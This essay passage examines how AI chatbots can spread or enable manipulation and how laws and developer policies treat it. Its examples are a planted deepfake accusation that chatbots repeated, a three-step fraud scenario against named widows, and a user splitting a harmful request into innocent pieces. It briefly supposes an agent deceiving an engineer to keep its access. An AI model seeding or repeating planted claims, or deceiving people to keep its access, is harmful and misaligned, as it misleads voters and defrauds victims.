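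Companies that run popular chatbots don't have this problem, because people come to them. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six of the leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. If a company or government secretly made one of them favour a candidate or product, it would have an audience without buying advertisements. Doing this would require control over the model or its instructions, which an ordinary fraudster doesn't have.

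### Claims planted for chatbots to repeat

People may be able to influence a chatbot's answers without controlling it. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared on X in which a supposed former student falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of sexual assault. The video was probably AI-generated. By the next day, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) had reported that the real man whose name the video used denied appearing in it.

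An account about a month old had posted the video. Three large verified accounts reposted it about 12 hours later, and it had more than 850,000 views in its first day, according to IBTimes UK's *Russia-Linked AI Fakes Steal Real Americans' Identities To Target Democratic Senate Candidates* (2026). Several groups of researchers connected it to Storm-1516, a Russian operation that in 2024 had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, then the Democratic vice-presidential candidate. X removed the first posts, but copies were still circulating a week later.

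The following morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation when NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked about it. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, discusses the case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. She thinks a chatbot makes such a claim seem like an authoritative answer and helps it reach far more people than a post could.

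The case does show that planted claims can get into chatbots' answers within a day. Brandt's point about authority is plausible too, since a voter who is unsure about a video may ask a chatbot to check it. Her point about reach is harder to support. Nobody has reported how many people asked a chatbot about Talarico that morning, and many of those who did had probably already heard the rumour.

Broader tests make chatbots look more reliable. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters worked with NewsGuard to write questions based on 30 false stories from China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time on average, which was better than ordinary search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the search engines but still rejected most of the stories. People may therefore be safer asking a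 chatbot about propaganda than using a search engine.

Two years earlier, NewsGuard had found that ten chatbots repeated Russian propaganda in about a third of their answers (Sankaran, 2024, *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns*). Chatbots may have improved since then, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the earlier test included requests from someone openly trying to produce disinformation.

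Timing may explain the difference between NPR's results and the Talarico case. The false stories NPR used had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and its article came out at the end of August, so fact-checkers had probably dealt with most of them. On the morning after the Talarico video, a chatbot could find little except the accusation. Researchers call this a data void, a subject on which reliable information doesn't yet exist. Search engines have had the same problem for years.

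The French agency and Storm-1516 exploited automated systems in different ways. The agency designed its articles to raise its sites' search rankings, so they could have had some influence even if few people read them, though Anthropic gives no evidence that this worked. Storm-1516 needed one video, a few accounts with large followings and a good moment to post it. It isn't clear that the group was trying to influence chatbots. Brandt suggests chatbots should tell users when they have found little information or only poor sources, which would help most during the first day, before anyone has published a correction.

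## How laws and developers' rules treat information that is already public

California's SB 53, which covers the most powerful AI models, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but they don't have to count risks from information that people can already get elsewhere. Rules in Europe and at some AI companies focus less on information and more on what an AI does to people.

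### Two state laws

California's governor approved *SB 53* on 29 September 2025. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a model's output doesn't count towards catastrophic risk under the law if the same information is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model like those behind chatbots).

The amended text of New York's RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's exclusion word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

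The clause is narrower than one law firm's summary suggests. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as excluding risks from "publicly accessible information". That description would cover a list of recent widows with their telephone numbers, because each entry comes from a public register. The clause itself probably doesn't cover the list, since nobody has published anything similar. It more plausibly covers the thirty-page report on tactics, which resembles catalogues that volunteers and regulators have already published. Courts may read "substantially similar" differently, but the phrase at least allows for a compilation being more dangerous than its parts.

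Under the clause, a developer also can't excuse an answer by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same one, so developers can't use each release as the baseline for the next. It's less clear whether a chatbot's answer counts as a public source once somebody posts it on a website.

However, the exclusion makes little difference for manipulation, because neither state defines catastrophic risk in terms of manipulation. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. It must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

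Those crimes include extortion and "theft by false pretense", which means obtaining people's property by lying to them. An agent that defrauded pensioners by itself would come close to meeting the definition. But if each victim lost $20,000, it would need more than 50,000 victims, and a court would have to treat all those frauds as one incident. If an operator read and approved the letters, the case would probably fall outside the definition. A covert campaign to swing an election would usually fall outside it too, because it need not injure anyone or destroy any property.

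The laws come closer to covering the case where the agent itself gains. New York requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The software agent that writes to an engineer to keep its access wouldn't necessarily count as such an incident. If she works for a company that only uses the model, the agent has deceived a customer, not its developer.

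Neither exclusion sets rules for what a model answers. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to publish a required document, making a false statement or breaking its own published framework, but not simply for writing the thirty pages or refusing to. So the two laws are weak evidence that lawmakers consider research on manipulation harmless. Lawmakers decided which dangers the largest companies must account for, and they left out most manipulation whether or not the tactics are public.

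### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic introduced in January 2026 and uses in training, sets out how the company wants its model to behave. One of its examples is much like the request for the thirty pages. Anthropic writes that compiling a research report on deceptive manipulation tactics might be fine, but helping someone manipulate another person into self-harm might not be. The document's honesty rules cover only what Claude itself asserts, so an accurate report about lying doesn't break them. Claude has to decide such cases by weighing the likely harm against the benefits.

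Anthropic lists eight considerations for Claude to use in that weighing, and one is how much difference its help makes, "e.g., if the request involves freely available information". The others are how likely the harm is, how severe and how widespread it would be, whether Claude would be its immediate cause, whether the person harmed consented, how far Claude would be responsible, and how vulnerable the people involved are. A letter to a lonely widower could use only public facts and well-known tricks and still raise concerns under most of the other seven.

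Anthropic also suggests imagining that 1,000 different people have sent the same message. If they all ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas, most are curious or worried about safety, the information is easy to find, and Claude should tell them what not to mix. The exercise can be written as a simple inequality, though Anthropic doesn't do so. Let f be the share of people who would misuse the answer, B the average benefit to each of the others, and H the average harm the answer adds for each person who misuses it. Answering does more good than harm if

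(1 − f) × B > f × H

If 1% of people would misuse the answer, refusing is better only when the added harm from each of them is more than 99 times the benefit to each of the others. If half would misuse it, the harm only has to exceed the benefit. Public availability lowers the added harm, because the misusers could have managed without the answer, but it doesn't change the share of people who would misuse it. Both are low for the teacher's request. Both are high for a request to frighten a particular widow into moving her savings, because no published document contains the answer and few people with good intentions would ask for it.

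Anthropic considers Claude's character as well as this kind of calculation. It wants Claude to be more hesitant when someone asks for step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases at home, even if they are available elsewhere, because providing them without hesitation wouldn't fit Claude's character. Someone who accepts the argument about public documents will find this unsatisfying, since a refusal protects nobody if the instructions are easy to find online. A better reason for caution is that the wording of the request is evidence about who sent it.

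Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats direct harm as generally worse than harm that someone else commits with Claude's help. It compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. Both may have done wrong, but the first is more culpable. The distinction between applying manipulation tactics and researching them is similar, so Claude has a reason to treat writing to the widow more seriously than explaining how such letters work.

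This leaves much to the model's judgement. Manipulation isn't among the seven things Claude must never do under any instructions, although helping a group seize extreme and illegitimate power is. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes. The company's September report gives examples, such as Claude writing campaign plans and inventing personas for Iranian propaganda offices.

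Under the February 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, a model may summarise or translate hazardous information that a user supplies, even where it shouldn't produce the same information from scratch. The reasoning is similar to the argument about public information, since the user already has the material, but the exception depends on what that user has rather than on what the public could find. That version also allows persuasive political writing for a broad audience but forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. A speech could therefore be acceptable when a version that exploits one voter's fears is not, even if both use techniques from the same textbook.

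### Rules about conduct and capability

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans manipulative techniques only if they distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to their age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply whether or not the technique is publicly known.

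The requirement of significant harm makes the ban hard to test in advance. Akbulut and colleagues note that researchers can't ethically cause real harm to volunteers, so their experiments use small losses as a stand-in. Counting manipulative cues before release doesn't solve the problem, since the cues poorly predicted whether people changed their minds.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers an earlier stage. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Signatories must assess their most capable models for four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The manipulation risk is that a model enables someone to distort behaviour or beliefs strategically, for example by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. This is the code's clearest difference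 from the California and New York laws, under which a developer can assess every catastrophic risk listed without considering whether its model can shift an election.

Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation is also about capability. A model meets it if it can "systematically and substantially" change people and add harm at severe scale. "Systematically" describes what the model does to people, not how well it reads documents, so the threshold fits the second reading of the reply.

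But the wording fits some dangerous models poorly. A strict reading of "substantially" would miss a model that changed each person's behaviour only slightly, even if it reached enough people to add a thousand victims. A looser reading that added those small changes together could also cover ordinary advertising software.

Anthropic changed its rules for customers in October 2026. According to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company had already banned networks of fake accounts and invented news sites, but the restrictions were scattered across several sections. A new section on deceptive campaigns, in force from 12 November, applies to both political and commercial activity. It covers hiding who is behind a message, amplifying the message through fake accounts, and building the tools for an influence operation.

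One clause addresses claims planted for chatbots to repeat. Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* quotes a ban on seeding the sources that search engines and AI systems use with content that misrepresents its origin. The example given, a set of sites that pretend to be unrelated and support the same claims, describes the French agency's network well.

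The new policy is looser in two other ways. It no longer lists automated publishing among the high-risk uses, which must meet extra requirements on human review and disclosure. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports that the policy also drops a blanket ban on personalised voter targeting, but still forbids deceptive targeting and the misuse of personal data. Someone can therefore use Claude to write to thousands of voters in their own languages if the letters are honest about who sent them. That seems sensible, since health services also send tailored messages in bulk to remind people about vaccinations. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) describes its focus as how people use the products, and doesn't rule out whole industries.

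### OpenAI's change of course on persuasion

OpenAI has moved persuasion out of its main system for managing dangerous capabilities. In February 2025 it launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, much like the one in the example. It did not let other companies build products on the underlying model through its API while it reconsidered how to assess the real-world risk of persuasion.

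This precaution makes more sense if the danger lay in how the reports could be used than in the reports themselves, which paying ChatGPT users could already request. A person using ChatGPT has to copy each answer by hand, whereas a program connected to the interface could send thousands of messages unattended. OpenAI itself thought the model was poorly suited to mass disinformation because it was slow and expensive to run.

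In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories that its Preparedness Framework tracks. The revised framework tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do before, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In June 2025 it released deep research models through its API after all.

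This has some merit, because a campaign that changes opinions over several months gives investigators time to notice it and the company time to ban the accounts involved. But developers must measure a capability in a tracked category before release, while an investigation starts only after somebody has misused it. The requirement that harm be instant or irreversible also suits weapons better than fraud, since a victim may be deceived over several weeks and still never get the money back.

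### Three requests

The rules are easier to compare using specific requests. Suppose a user first asks an agent to summarise published manipulation tactics for a media-literacy course. The user then asks it to turn the summary into a plan for getting money out of 12 named widows in Leeds, with a cover story and a choice of tactics for each. Finally, the user asks it to carry out the plan by writing to them.

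| | Summarise the tactics | Plan for named people | Run the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | Excluded if a similar summary is public | Not a listed risk | Counts only at catastrophic scale and without human oversight |
| Anthropic's constitution | Probably fine | Refuse, given the purpose | Refuse; Claude would be the direct cause |
| Anthropic's usage policy | Allowed | Forbidden as a contribution to real-world harm | Forbidden |
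| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Not covered | Probably not covered if a person carries it out | Banned if significant harm is likely |
| Google's threshold | Irrelevant to the threshold | Weak evidence of capability | Relevant if the model could do it at severe scale |

Public availability is a good reason to grant the first request, because the course summary contains little that the teacher, or a fraudster posing as one, couldn't find without the agent. The pupils may also benefit, and none of these rules gives a developer much reason to refuse.

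The reason doesn't apply to the second request. The tactics are still public, but the user is now asking which tactic to use on which woman and what to tell her. Even if every fact about each woman is in a public register, no one has published that plan. The problem is that the plan matches particular people with tactics meant to bypass their reasoning. Naming people isn't a problem by itself. For example, an agent could reasonably help a hospice plan letters to 12 named donors if the letters were honest.

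By the third request, it no longer matters that a regulator has publicly described the trick, because the harm comes from the lies the agent tells the widows.

Someone could spread a harmful request over a conversation, asking first for tactics that work on bereaved people, then for a sample letter, and giving a name only at the end. Anthropic's constitution anticipates this to some extent. It advises Claude to think about its answers as policies, partly because users may split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. It also allows Claude to stay wary after someone shows harmful intent. For example, Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to someone who says he wants to kill his sister with it, and it can remain cautious for the rest of the conversation even if he claims he was joking.

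The rules differ most on the second request. Anthropic forbids using Claude to build the infrastructure for a deceptive campaign, so a user can break its policy before anyone receives a message. Article 5 covers AI systems that themselves use manipulative techniques. If a fraudster uses the plan to make the calls himself, the AI has manipulated nobody, and the police would have to rely on ordinary fraud law.

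They also differ on how much harm is enough for them to apply. One person's loss of their savings could be significant harm under Article 5, but it is far below California's billion-dollar threshold and Google's "severe scale". The thresholds differ partly because a developer can't redesign a model around every fraud, while a court must be able to help one victim without waiting for many more.

The second request may also be the developer's last chance to intervene, because a company can watch for the third only if its own model sends the messages. If the fraudster gets the plan from Claude and then gives it to an open model on his own computer, Anthropic will never see the messages.
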